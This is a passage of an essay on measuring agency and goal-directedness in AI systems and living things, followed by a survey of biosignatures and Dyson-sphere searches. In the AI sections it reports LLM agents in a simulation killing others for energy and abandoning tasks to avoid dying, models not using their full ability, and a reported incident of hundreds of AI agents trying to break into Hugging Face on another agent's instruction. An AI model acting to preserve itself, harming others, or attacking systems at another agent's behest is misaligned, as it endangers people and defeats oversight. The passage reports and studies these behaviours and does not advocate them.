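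Language models complicate this verdict, because they can respond to new information while their weights stay the same. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text maps of small mazes and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17 per cent of runs. This is close to what Kenton and colleagues ask for, since the model's behaviour changed when the effect of having the key changed.

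The model still had some tendency to move towards the useless key. In the mazes without a door, 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In other mazes, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. A system optimising only for reaching the goal square would have had no reason to prefer that route.

### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

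Both tests so far sort systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a number instead, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal:

1. Choose the decisions to study and a utility function that the system might be trying to maximise.
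2. For each level of success the system could achieve, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This allows for agents that pursue a goal badly.
3. Find which of these behaviours best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

Suppose that a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it eight times in ten. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to the direction of the cheese and 0.2 to the other, while the random prediction gives 0.5 to each. The mouse's score is

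0.8 log<sub>2</sub>(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log<sub>2</sub>(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that moved at random would score zero. The scores of separate decisions add up, so 100 choices like the first mouse's, at about 0.28 bits each, would give about 28 bits. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

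Like optimisation power, this score falls when the goal is easy. MacDermott and colleagues placed a program in a simulated world where it had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, the program's score for reaching it fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. The score stayed high when they instead calculated it for the goal that best fitted the program's behaviour, because the program always went to the nearest part of the area and so looked like a system with a narrower goal.

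Looking for an AI system's goal raises the same problem as the gravel heap, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards doing that. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little use in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. An observer has to measure effects outside the system instead, such as whether a program passes its tests, and may miss the effect that matters.

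These scores also mix motivation with ability, since a clumsy system may fail at a goal it pursues as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, but the model could measure as often as it liked. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. A model that reaches 17 centimetres when its measuring skill should let it reach 18 scores two-thirds. The researchers estimated this skill by having each model find the height of one block in a separate task.

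The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task at each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each and got 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres for two of them, a difference far smaller than the likely error. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not bring it up to its full ability.

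The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using all their ability. But all eight models are old, and a low score may have more than one cause. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers also train models to be brief and to finish on time. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those goals instead of the one in its instructions.

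### Predictability and active inference

Two papers from 2026 measure agency without specifying an outside goal. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) measure how well a system's state and action together predict its next state. They divide the mutual information between the state-action pair and the next state by the total entropy of the state, the action and the next state. Without an action, the result can be at most 0.5. A simulated double pendulum scored about 0.48, and trained programs controlling a simulated running robot scored about 0.33.

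The example of a lamp shows why an action lowers the score. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off and stays as it is, its present and next states each have 1 bit of entropy and share 1 bit, so the score is 1/2. If someone instead presses the switch half the time, at random, the action adds another bit of entropy, but the state and action together still share only 1 bit with the next state, so the score falls to 1/3.

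But a loose wire that flipped the lamp at random half the time would get the same score and meet all three of the paper's conditions for agency. The state of the lamp does not determine what the wire does, the wire affects what happens next, and the present state and the flip predict the next state better than the next state predicts them. A chess program that always made the same move in the same position would fail the first condition. The measure therefore does not detect agency unless the observer already knows that the action comes from an agent.

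The method works better for detecting disturbances. In 168 trials, Hafez and colleagues disturbed the running robot by changing its surroundings or adding noise to its senses and movements. Their measures detected 89 per cent of the disturbances, compared with 44 per cent for a monitor that tracked only the robot's reward. They conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence, because these systems do not check how well their own learning is working or change what they can observe and do. Ashby was similarly interested in machines that reorganise themselves. Their requirement for intelligence is stricter than Yudkowsky's, under which a system can be intelligent even if its designers do the checking.

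*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) includes self-maintenance in its definition of an agent. Active inference extends the free energy principle to the choice of actions. Kapelko's ideal agent maintains itself by balancing curiosity, which leads it to improve its predictions, with empowerment, the amount of control it has over its future. An agent has 2 bits of empowerment if its four possible moves lead to four different places, and none if every move leaves it in the same spot. Kapelko proposes measuring a system's agency by how closely its behaviour matches that of the ideal agent.

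Kapelko admits that the definition has weak formal foundations, and supports it mainly by checking that it can account for six common instrumental goals, including self-preservation and gathering resources. The formula is also a problem, because an agent is supposed to minimise a weighted sum that includes empowerment, which it should increase. The weight on empowerment would therefore have to be negative. A more basic difficulty is that the ideal agent keeps its options open. A machine that locked itself in a cell because that was the best way to achieve its only goal would score badly, however well it planned.

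### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. In their view, the result shows only how well the observer's model fits the system.

Goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. Each description can lead to a different score. In some situations, behaviour also gives no evidence of a goal. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse aiming for the hole looks the same as one wandering at random.

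The problem is harder when there are other agents. Suppose that two mice compete for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. She has to decide whether her rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, while he may be reasoning about her in the same way. The number of possible strategies grows so quickly that an exact calculation soon becomes impossible. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents, instead of assuming that an internal goal causes each agent's behaviour.

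Looking inside the system does not avoid the question of detail. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) look for behaviour that is nearly optimal for many reward functions that rarely give rewards. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the method also trains a classifier to recognise goal-directed systems from their internal activity. Someone has to choose the classifier's training examples, and that choice already reflects a view about what a goal is.

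The best reply seems to come from the philosopher List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*. Physicists believe in gravity because they need it to explain how things move. Similarly, if we cannot explain a system's behaviour well without attributing beliefs and goals to it, that is evidence that it really has them. The need for such an explanation is a sign of agency, not what agency consists of. This evidence stands even though engineers can also describe the system as a set of calculations. We can describe a voter as a collection of firing neurons, but we would still need to mention her preferences to explain why she voted as she did.

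This reply gives more support to the claim that there is an agent than to any exact account of what the agent wants. Experiments can settle some details. If we replace the cheese with bread and the mouse runs just as fast, it probably wanted food in general. But Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and beliefs. A mouse that goes right may want cheese and believe the cheese is on the right, or dislike cheese and believe the cheese is on the left.

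If we know an agent's goal, we can learn a lot about its beliefs. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that continue to choose well when someone changes how their surroundings work. Suppose such an agent wants to cure patients and has two treatments. If it switches from one to the other when the chance of a hidden condition reaches 30 per cent, it must consider them equally good at that point, which gives one equation about their effects. With enough of these equations, an observer can reconstruct the causal model that the agent's choices imply.

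Evidence from inside a model can also narrow the possibilities. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs to read GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity and found a rough map of the maze, including the model's own position and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so a wrong turn may come from a mistaken map rather than a different goal. A network may not use all the information that can be read from it, but the match between map and moves makes it more likely that the model uses the map. Observers may have to accept that a system can definitely have goals even when no single description of them is correct.

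### Bits and breadth

AI systems can now reach outcomes with very high optimisation power. Levine writes that they take part in mathematical discovery and often produce proofs that a computer can check. One automated system writes proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, that two given programs will cooperate.

A checkable proof suits the optimisation account well, because the goal is known and a checker can test whether the proof meets it. Suppose a proof is 10,000 characters long and uses an alphabet of 64 symbols, so that specifying it exactly takes 60,000 bits. Even if 2<sup>10,000</sup> other strings of the same length would also pass, random typing would produce a valid proof with a probability of about one in 2<sup>50,000</sup>, so the proof scores about 50,000 bits against that baseline. The score would be much lower if the baseline were an existing program that tries short proofs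 one after another, and for an easy theorem it might be close to zero. A proof that people and earlier programs had long failed to find would keep a high score under any reasonable baseline.

The number of bits does not measure how much of the optimisation was the program's own. The program learned from proofs that people wrote, and its developers adjusted its training. Some of the optimisation therefore happened before the program was put to use, as it did with Deep Blue.

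Intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense also requires success in many domains. Language models differ greatly from Deep Blue in this respect, since one model may write software, draft a letter and find its way through a maze. They can also carry out much longer tasks than before. Levine reports that by May 2026, on a set of software tasks, a system could complete about half the time tasks that would take a skilled person about sixteen hours. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. This is strong evidence of planning over many steps, but only in software. Everitt and colleagues' results are a reason not to infer breadth from separate tests, because the models they tested could do each part of a task and still do badly when they had to combine the parts.

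### Systems that other people keep going

The maintenance account leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. A language model's weights are in an extremely improbable state, but they stay that way because people store them, copy them and replace broken disks. Stored weights are like a stone in that they can last for years without power. A running model is more like a hurricane, because it stops as soon as its energy supply does. The model usually does nothing to keep itself going in either case.

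The scrambling test of Kolchinsky and Wolpert gives a similar result in the short term. If we gave a model false information about the weather for an hour, its answers would get worse but its weights would be unharmed. Over several years the result might differ, because companies replace models that serve their users badly. A model's knowledge would then affect how long it lasts, but only because people decide which models to keep.

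Several writers conclude that such systems have no agency of their own. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), the philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros describe ChatGPT as a kind of talking library. They set three conditions for an autonomous agent: it must produce and maintain itself through its own activity, generate its own standards of success, and be a lasting source of its interactions with its surroundings. They argue that language models fail the first two and at best partly meet the third, since a chatbot normally waits for someone to write to it.

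The biologist Johannes Jaeger likewise argues that organisms can have goals of their own because they produce themselves, while an algorithm works in a world where someone else has already defined the problem. He adds that engineers deliberately separate software from the hardware it runs on, while a cell has no such separation.

López-Díaz and Gershenson explain self-production in terms of time. The parts of a cell wear out at different rates, and the cell has to rebuild each one before its loss becomes fatal. A model's weights do not wear out in this way, and if a disk fails, the model does not rebuild it. But López-Díaz and Gershenson do not treat this as a simple test separating all organisms from all possible machines. A robot that made its own spare parts and anticipated when it would need them could meet more of their conditions than a chatbot does.

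List defends the functionalist view that agency depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of or who maintains it. He requires that we have good reason to explain the system in terms of beliefs and desires, that it has alternatives to choose from, and that its beliefs and desires make a difference to what it does. These conditions apply to the system as a whole, so an AI system could meet them even though a computer chip has no goals, just as a person can even though a neuron has none. List does not claim that any current AI system meets all the conditions, and he accepts that models which give inconsistent answers to different users may lack stable beliefs.

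The source of a goal seems a weak reason to deny that a system has it. People do not choose the genes or upbringing that shape their desires, and List argues that nobody could be free if freedom required that choice. Dependence on others does not prove that a system lacks goals either. A patient in intensive care may need a machine to breathe for her and still have plans for next year. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that her cells still repair themselves, but it is hard to see why that would make the plans hers.

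The claim that people supply an AI system's goals is also becoming less accurate. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents set out to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal. A defender of the self-maintenance account can correctly point out that none of these agents needed to succeed in order to survive. That distinction is useful, but an observer would still need to know the agents' goal to predict what they would do next.

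### Survival in a simulated world

Researchers can give language models something like a need for food. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami placed agents run by language models in a simulated world where each agent used up energy and died when it ran out. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another, but nobody had programmed them to try to survive.

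The agents shared resources and reproduced when resources were plentiful. Under extreme scarcity, some killed others for their energy, and the attack rate rose above 80 per cent in the strongest models. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly area. Many gave up the task to avoid dying, and the share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 per cent.

The results suggest that models learn patterns of self-preservation from their training text, which is full of people and characters who want to live. They do not show that the models maintain themselves. When an agent died in the simulation, a number reached zero and the model's weights were unaffected. The simulated agent might well pass the scrambling test, because it would die sooner if the researchers gave it a false map of the food, but the model controlling it would fail, since its existence did not depend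 on the map. A stricter experiment would make agents earn the money for their own computing, so that an agent that failed would stop running, though people would still have to enforce the rule.

### Consciousness and moral status

The optimisation account implies very little about consciousness. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) takes its definition of agency from Kenton and colleagues, and calls it "functional" to distinguish it from agency that involves experience.

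The account may still matter for moral status, which is whether we owe a being anything for its own sake. Some philosophers think that a being with sufficiently rich goals has interests, and that frustrating them can harm it even if it feels nothing. On this view, breadth, planning and stable preferences would be evidence that a system has interests, but a high bit count alone would not. Deep Blue, for example, reached highly improbable outcomes, but few people would say that Kasparov wronged it by beating it. If having interests requires feeling, none of the tests of goal-directedness is enough to show that a system has them.

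The neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the maintenance account to explain feeling. He argues that the brain's basic task is to keep the body alive, which it does by predicting and regulating the body's internal state. He thinks emotions and the sense of being a self grow out of this regulation. If so, consciousness would depend on being alive, or on something close to it, and a language model would be a poor candidate however well it could talk about feelings. Seth thinks artificial consciousness would become more plausible if machines became more like living things.

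In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building such machines as robots made of soft materials, with sensors throughout their bodies. The robots would have to keep their internal conditions within safe limits. Because damage could threaten a robot's existence, events would be good or bad for the robot itself. Man and Damasio thought this might give it something equivalent to feelings.

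The main objection is that self-maintenance and feeling may just happen to occur together in the animals we know. Every being we are confident is conscious is also alive, so we have no clear case of feeling without self-maintenance. Self-maintenance does not seem to be enough for feeling, because bacteria maintain themselves and most people doubt that they feel anything. It is harder to say whether it is necessary. A functionalist would argue that if feelings come from the way a brain keeps track of its body, then a computer that tracked a simulated body in the same way would also have feelings. Seth would reply that a simulated storm does not make anything wet. This reply assumes that feeling is more like wetness than like calculation, since a simulated calculation gives a real answer.

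The two accounts would therefore direct moral concern towards different machines. If goals matter, a language model with lasting plans and no body would have the stronger claim. If feeling matters and depends on self-maintenance, a soft robot that could do little except avoid damage and look for a charger would have the stronger claim. Engineers who built the robot to find out whether it could feel would risk creating something that could suffer.

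## Looking for extraterrestrial life and technology through energy and chemistry

An astronomer can study a planet around another star only through its light. She cannot rerun the planet under different conditions, as a researcher can with a language model, or cut off its energy supply, as the explorer can with the slurry. But each gas absorbs particular wavelengths, so she can work out which gases the planet's air contains and ask whether that mixture would last if nothing maintained it.

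### Gases that should not last together

In 1965 James Lovelock proposed searching for life by looking for gases that react with each other. Oxygen and methane, for example, gradually turn into carbon dioxide and water. If a planet's air contains both, something must keep replacing them. The method does not depend on what organisms are made of or how they feed, as long as they release enough waste gas to change the air.

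*On detecting biospheres from chemical thermodynamic disequilibrium in planetary atmospheres* (Krissansen-Totton, Bergsman and Catling, 2015) estimates how much methane must enter Earth's atmosphere each year to keep its level steady. Methane makes up about 1.7 molecules in every million in the air, and each lasts about ten years. The atmosphere holds 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> moles of gas (a mole is about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> molecules), so about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> moles of methane, or 500 million tonnes, must be replaced each year. Roughly 90 per cent of the supply comes from living things. An astronomer who found a similar mixture of gases on another planet could ask whether volcanoes and rocks could produce methane that fast.

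To answer, she would need to know how quickly the gases disappear, which depends on the planet's surface as well as its air. Krissansen-Totton and colleagues therefore developed a second measure that needs fewer assumptions. It uses Gibbs free energy, a quantity that falls as a mixture reacts at constant temperature and pressure, and reaches its minimum at equilibrium. The calculation has three steps:

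1. Start with the observed amount of each gas, the temperature and the pressure.
2. Find the mixture of the same atoms that has the lowest possible free energy.
3. Subtract this minimum from the free energy of the observed mixture.

For an ideal gas mixture, the free energy is

G = Σ n<sub>i</sub>(g<sub>i</sub> + RT ln p<sub>i</sub>),

where n<sub>i</sub> is the number of moles of each gas, g<sub>i</sub> is the free energy of one mole of it at a pressure of 1 bar, p<sub>i</sub> is its share of the pressure in bars, T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant. The result of the subtraction is the available energy, the most useful work that anyone could get by letting the air react.

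On Mars, for example, a mole of air contains about 0.00056 moles of carbon monoxide and more than enough oxygen to burn it. Burning a whole mole of carbon monoxide under Martian conditions would release roughly 240,000 joules of free energy, so burning this trace would release about 130 joules. Hydrogen and ozone account for most of the rest of the free energy available in Martian air.

| Body | Available energy (joules per mole of air) | Main cause |
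|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 0.001 | Traces of hydrogen cyanide and carbon monoxide, from sunlight, deep mixing and infalling material |
| Venus | 0.06 | Sulphur alongside carbon dioxide, because sunlight breaks up sulphur gases |
| Uranus | At most 0.1 | Traces of carbon monoxide and other carbon gases in hydrogen |
| Titan, without its lakes | 1.2 | Ethane and acetylene alongside hydrogen, because of sunlight |
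| Earth, air only | 1.5 | Oxygen alongside methane, because of life |
| Mars | 136 | Carbon monoxide alongside oxygen, because sunlight splits carbon dioxide |
| Earth, air and ocean | 2,326 | Nitrogen and oxygen alongside liquid water, because of life |

Earth's air on its own is far closer to chemical equilibrium than Mars's air is. Earth's large disequilibrium appears only when the calculation includes the ocean, because nitrogen, oxygen and water can react to form nitric acid. At equilibrium, almost all the oxygen would be gone and the seas would be dilute acid. Lightning drives this reaction so slowly that it would need 20 to 200 million years to use up the oxygen. Photosynthesis keeps replacing the oxygen, and microbes that break down nitrates return nitrogen to the air.

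Lovelock's pair, oxygen and methane, contributes only 1.3 of Earth's 2,326 joules of available energy. It is still good evidence of life because methane disappears within years unless it is replaced. Available energy measures how far a mixture is from equilibrium, not how much work it takes to keep it there. For example, on a planet heavy enough to hold its hydrogen, hydrogen and nitrogen could remain together for a very long time with almost no replacement. An observer looking for evidence of maintenance therefore needs to know how quickly the gases would disappear without replacement, as well as how much energy is available.

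*How to Characterize Habitable Worlds and Signs of Life* (2019) objects that the measure is hard to generalise, since Earth stands out only to someone who knows it has an ocean. With a tenth as much water, Earth's figure would be 414 joules, only about three times that of Mars. Astronomers might detect an ocean on a distant planet by the starlight glinting off it, but measuring its depth would be harder. The ocean's saltiness and acidity would hardly affect the result.

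### Untouched energy on a dead planet

No planet's air is exactly at equilibrium. *Exoplanet Biosignatures* (2017) points out that starlight, volcanic gases, tides and internal heat all disturb the chemistry of lifeless planets. The right baseline is therefore the air that a lifeless planet of the same kind would have. The paper suggests gathering statistics on how planetary conditions and living processes affect the imbalance, so that astronomers can estimate how probable an observation is with life and without it. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio that Sober asked for.

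A lifeless planet may even have a larger chemical imbalance than an inhabited one. A large supply of easily used chemical energy suggests that there are no microbes to consume it. Wogan and Catling (2019), in *When is chemical disequilibrium in Earth-like planetary atmospheres a biosignature*, call such a supply an "anti-biosignature". They modelled Earth about four billion years ago, with volcanoes releasing 1 to 25 times as much gas as today. Without life, hydrogen, carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide built up over liquid water, creating a fairly large imbalance.

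They then added four kinds of microbe that live off chemicals instead of light. One kind makes methane and water from carbon dioxide and hydrogen. In the model, it keeps consuming hydrogen until the reaction yields only 30,000 joules per mole, about the energy a cell needs to make one mole of ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. Another kind consumes carbon monoxide as soon as it enters the ocean. Together, the microbes removed nearly all the original imbalance and left a smaller one between methane, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and water.

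*Disequilibrium biosignatures over Earth history and implications for detecting exoplanet life* (2018) argues that this smaller imbalance could be a sign of life. Sunlight destroys methane in the upper atmosphere, so something has to replace it, and lifeless processes on an Earth-like planet are very unlikely to supply more than 10 trillion moles a year. This would help detect life on planets like the early Earth. Wogan and Catling note that oxygen has been strongly detectable for only about the last eighth of the time that Earth has had life.

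Earth's imbalance thus fell when life began and rose again when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen. To interpret a large imbalance, Wogan and Catling ask how easily organisms could use it. Hydrogen and carbon dioxide need little energy to start reacting, so if both are plentiful, probably no organisms are consuming them. Nitrogen, oxygen and water need so much energy to start reacting that no organism can live off the mixture, so it can build up on a living planet. The inference about hydrogen and carbon dioxide assumes that any life would have spread widely enough to reach them, but a few microbes deep underground might leave the air almost unchanged.

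These cases show a difference between a living planet and a living cell. The early microbes kept themselves away from equilibrium, as Schrödinger said organisms must, but did so by bringing their surroundings closer to it. Oxygen keeps today's air out of equilibrium, but it is a by-product of photosynthesis, and no organism makes it for that purpose. Astronomers measure what organisms do to their surroundings and have to infer from this that something is maintaining itself.

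### Layers ordered by energy

*Energy-ordered resource stratification as an agnostic signature of life* (2025) suggests a sign of life that assumes no particular chemistry. Goyal and Tikhonov expect competing organisms to sort the chemicals they feed on into layers, with the most energetic used up nearest the source and the least energetic reaching furthest from it. On Earth, such layers occur in microbial mats and some parts of the sea.

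In their model, several resources enter at one end of a line and spread along it. Each species consumes one resource, and its growth rate at any point is

γ(YR − m) − Σ A<sub>j</sub>N<sub>j</sub>.

Y is the energy in a unit of the species' resource, R is the amount of the resource at that point, and m is the energy the species needs to maintain itself. N<sub>j</sub> is the abundance of each competitor, and A<sub>j</sub> is how much harm that competitor does. The number γ sets how strongly feeding leads to reproduction. Species also spread slowly along the line.

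The species with the richest food grows fastest near the source and drives out the others, whose food passes through uneaten. The species with the next richest food then takes over the region beyond. This repeats further from the source until the resources form layers in order of energy. Goyal and Tikhonov ran 1,000 simulations under randomly chosen conditions, and the layers reliably formed in this order when reproduction and competition were both strong enough.

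The layers did not form without both reproduction and competition. Without reproduction, how far a resource spread was unrelated to its energy, and without competition, all the species lived together and used up all the resources in the same places. The prediction also requires the resources to come mainly from one direction, and the organisms to be able to use most of the energy in their food. Evolution took millions of years to produce organisms that could digest lignin, the tough material in wood, so a young ecosystem might leave an energy-rich resource unused. The pattern still appeared when species ate several foods, shared a food or lived on one another's waste.

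Lifeless processes, such as settling sediment, also make layers, but there is no general reason for those layers to follow the order of energy. Five layers in random order would have a one in 120 chance of matching this order, which corresponds to about 7 bits of information. For ten layers, it would be about 22 bits. In an interview with Washington University in St. Louis, Tikhonov said that finding the pattern in a Martian rock would be strong evidence of life.

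The simulations alone cannot establish this. In the equations, energy affects only growth, so switching off reproduction was bound to remove its effect. Whether lifeless chemistry can imitate the pattern depends on how real reactions behave. A reaction's speed depends mainly on the energy needed to start it, which Goyal and Tikhonov expect to be unrelated to the energy it releases. But in some families of similar reactions, those that release more energy also tend to start more easily, and such a family might form layers in the same order without life. The test would be more convincing with resources that react in very different ways.

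The pattern is also hard to observe. Goyal and Tikhonov think telescopes probably could not detect it, except perhaps as layers in an atmosphere, and current methods of collecting samples from other worlds preserve little of the samples' structure. The explorer, who can push a probe slowly into the slurry, can look for it much more easily.

### The heat of a star-sized civilisation

Technology also uses energy, which astronomers may be able to detect as waste heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson considered a civilisation that surrounds its star with structures to collect its light. Whatever the civilisation does with the energy, nearly all of it ends up as heat. The structures must radiate this heat into space, or they would keep getting hotter. Astronomers could therefore look for a star that gives off more infrared light than expected.

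The temperature of a complete shell follows from setting the power it radiates equal to the power of the star:

L = 4πR²σT<sup>4</sup>.

The Sun's power, L, is 3.83 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. If the shell is at Earth's distance from the Sun, its radius, R, is 1.50 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> in SI units. Only the outer surface loses heat to space, since heat radiated inwards strikes another part of the shell. Each square metre of the outer surface must therefore radiate about 1,360 watts. If that surface is a perfect radiator, its temperature, T, is 394 kelvin, or about 120°C. Its radiation then peaks at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres, compared with 0.5 micrometres for sunlight. A shell twice as far away would be at about 5°C, and its radiation would peak at about 10 micrometres.

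Bodifee and de Loore (1985), in *On the Occurrence and Appearance of Galactic Life Forms*, extended the argument to advanced life in general. They thought that astronomers could not predict what alien organisms would look like, but that all such organisms would have to take in usable energy and give off waste and heat. They expected advanced life to be detectable by its strong, low-energy radiation and doubted that searches for messages would succeed. But their criterion also fits a cloud of dust, which absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared.

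### The Project Hephaistos candidates

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for Dyson spheres, including partial ones that catch only some of a star's light. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) set upper limits on how common they could be within about 16,000 light years. The limits were weak except for nearly complete spheres, because dusty young stars also give off extra infrared, as Dyson spheres would. For the same project, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars and selected seven candidates. All seven were red dwarfs (small, cool stars) with no obvious signs of youth. Between 7 and 17 per cent of their light appeared to be infrared from something much cooler than a star.

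Planetary collisions can surround a star with warm dust, but the few red dwarfs known to have this much dust also emit a particular red light from hydrogen, and the candidates did not. The other natural explanation was a distant galaxy behind each star. The infrared survey had used WISE, a space telescope whose images at the relevant wavelengths were too blurred to separate two objects a few arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

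In July and September 2025, the James Webb Space Telescope observed two of the candidates, known as D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report that both have a galaxy about one arcsecond from the star. Candidate D's galaxy probably contains a giant black hole that is swallowing matter behind thick dust, and E's is a dusty galaxy that is forming many new stars. The star's share of the light falls steeply at longer wavelengths:

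| Wavelength (micrometres) | Star's share, candidate D | Star's share, candidate E |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 15 | 2% | 10% |

A Dyson sphere with the inferred temperature would appear less than about 0.01 arcseconds across, so the light from the galaxies cannot come from structures around the stars. Dorminey (2026), in *NASA's Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates*, writes that the search has again found nothing.

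The other five candidates are also doubtful. In 2024 and 2025, Tongtian Ren and colleagues found radio emission close to several of them. Only about 0.5 per cent of red dwarfs give off detectable, steady radio waves, but many galaxies do. In 2026 they also found that most of the seven candidates appear in slightly different positions in visible and infrared light, as expected if the light came from two objects. Zackrisson and colleagues think that faint, dusty galaxies could explain all seven.

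The 2024 paper had concluded that background galaxies could account for only a minority of the candidates. It estimated a chance of about 1.2 in 100,000 that a suitable galaxy would lie within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star. It multiplied this by the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments. But some of those stars may have been detectable only because a galaxy was behind them. Using all five million stars instead gives about 60 alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues consider this figure unreliable too, since other checks would have excluded many of the galaxies. Even so, while an alignment with any particular star is unlikely, seven among five million stars would not be surprising.

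The same method can reveal much larger civilisations. *129 galaxies passées au crible pour traquer une civilisation extraterrestre* (Adrien, 2026) describes a search of 129 galaxies for heat from civilisations that use a large share of their stars' energy. Here too, dust could explain the heat, because in a galaxy like the one behind candidate E it turns much of the starlight into infrared.

### From energy use to mind

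If astronomers found a planet with plenty of oxygen and methane, and ruled out every lifeless source they could think of, they would have good evidence of metabolism but not of intelligence, because microbes alone could produce both gases. DeMarines points out that someone watching Earth from afar would have seen signs of life billions of years ago and then relatively slow changes in the atmosphere. Nervous systems, toolmaking and language appeared during this time without leaving a mark the observer would have recognised.

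Some human activity affected the planet's chemistry before industry. DeMarines cites an estimate that humans released 70 to 84 per cent of all their reactive nitrogen between the start of farming, about 8,000 years ago, and industrialisation. In principle, then, farming could reveal intelligent life long before radio does. But according to another study she cites, a planet would need 30 to 100 billion people before astronomers could detect the effect on its atmosphere. They would also have to establish that farmers, rather than some new kind of microbe, had caused it.

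A Dyson sphere looks like better evidence of a mind, because such a large artificial flow of energy would arguably take planning to create. Someone would have to move an enormous amount of material into orbit and keep the collectors from colliding, and would get little in return until the first ones worked.

This is a good argument once astronomers know that the flow is artificial, but neither the infrared light nor the size of the flow shows that. A forest can catch most of the sunlight that falls on it, and microbes filled Earth's air with oxygen, without anyone planning either. A stronger reason to think a swarm of collectors around a star is artificial is that natural selection would have trouble producing one. Natural selection works through small changes that help organisms survive where they already live, and an organism adapted to a planet would gain nothing from leaving it before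 it could live in space. An evolved swarm is therefore unlikely, though not impossible. Bodifee and de Loore even thought that cold clouds between the stars might suit advanced life better than planets.

Even a clearly designed swarm might not contain a mind now. Machines that repaired and copied themselves could go on collecting starlight long after their makers had died out. The heat would then be evidence that something was still maintaining the swarm, and the design would be evidence that a mind had once existed.

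### Civilisations that give off little heat

Using energy efficiently does not by itself hide a civilisation. If it absorbs all of its star's light and neither stores the energy nor beams it elsewhere, it must give off the same amount of heat however efficiently it uses the light. But it can give off that heat at a lower temperature. A shell at 30 times Earth's distance from the Sun, about as far out as Neptune, would be at 72 kelvin and radiate most strongly at about 40 micrometres, beyond the longest wavelength WISE observed, 22 micrometres.

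Cold surroundings also suit computers, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. At 72 kelvin, the same power could in theory erase more than five times as many bits as at 394 kelvin. Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation* suggests that machines might do better to collect energy from brown dwarfs, objects with a few per cent of the Sun's mass and about a hundred-thousandth of its brightness. A complete shell around one would give off only a hundred-thousandth as much heat as a shell around the Sun. If both shells were at the same temperature, a telescope could detect the brown dwarf's shell only out to about 1/300 of the distance.

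A civilisation may also need very little energy. The Hephaistos candidates stood out because roughly a tenth of their light seemed to be waste heat. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, or about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output, so a search of this kind would miss us.

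## Looking for extraterrestrial minds in objects and signals

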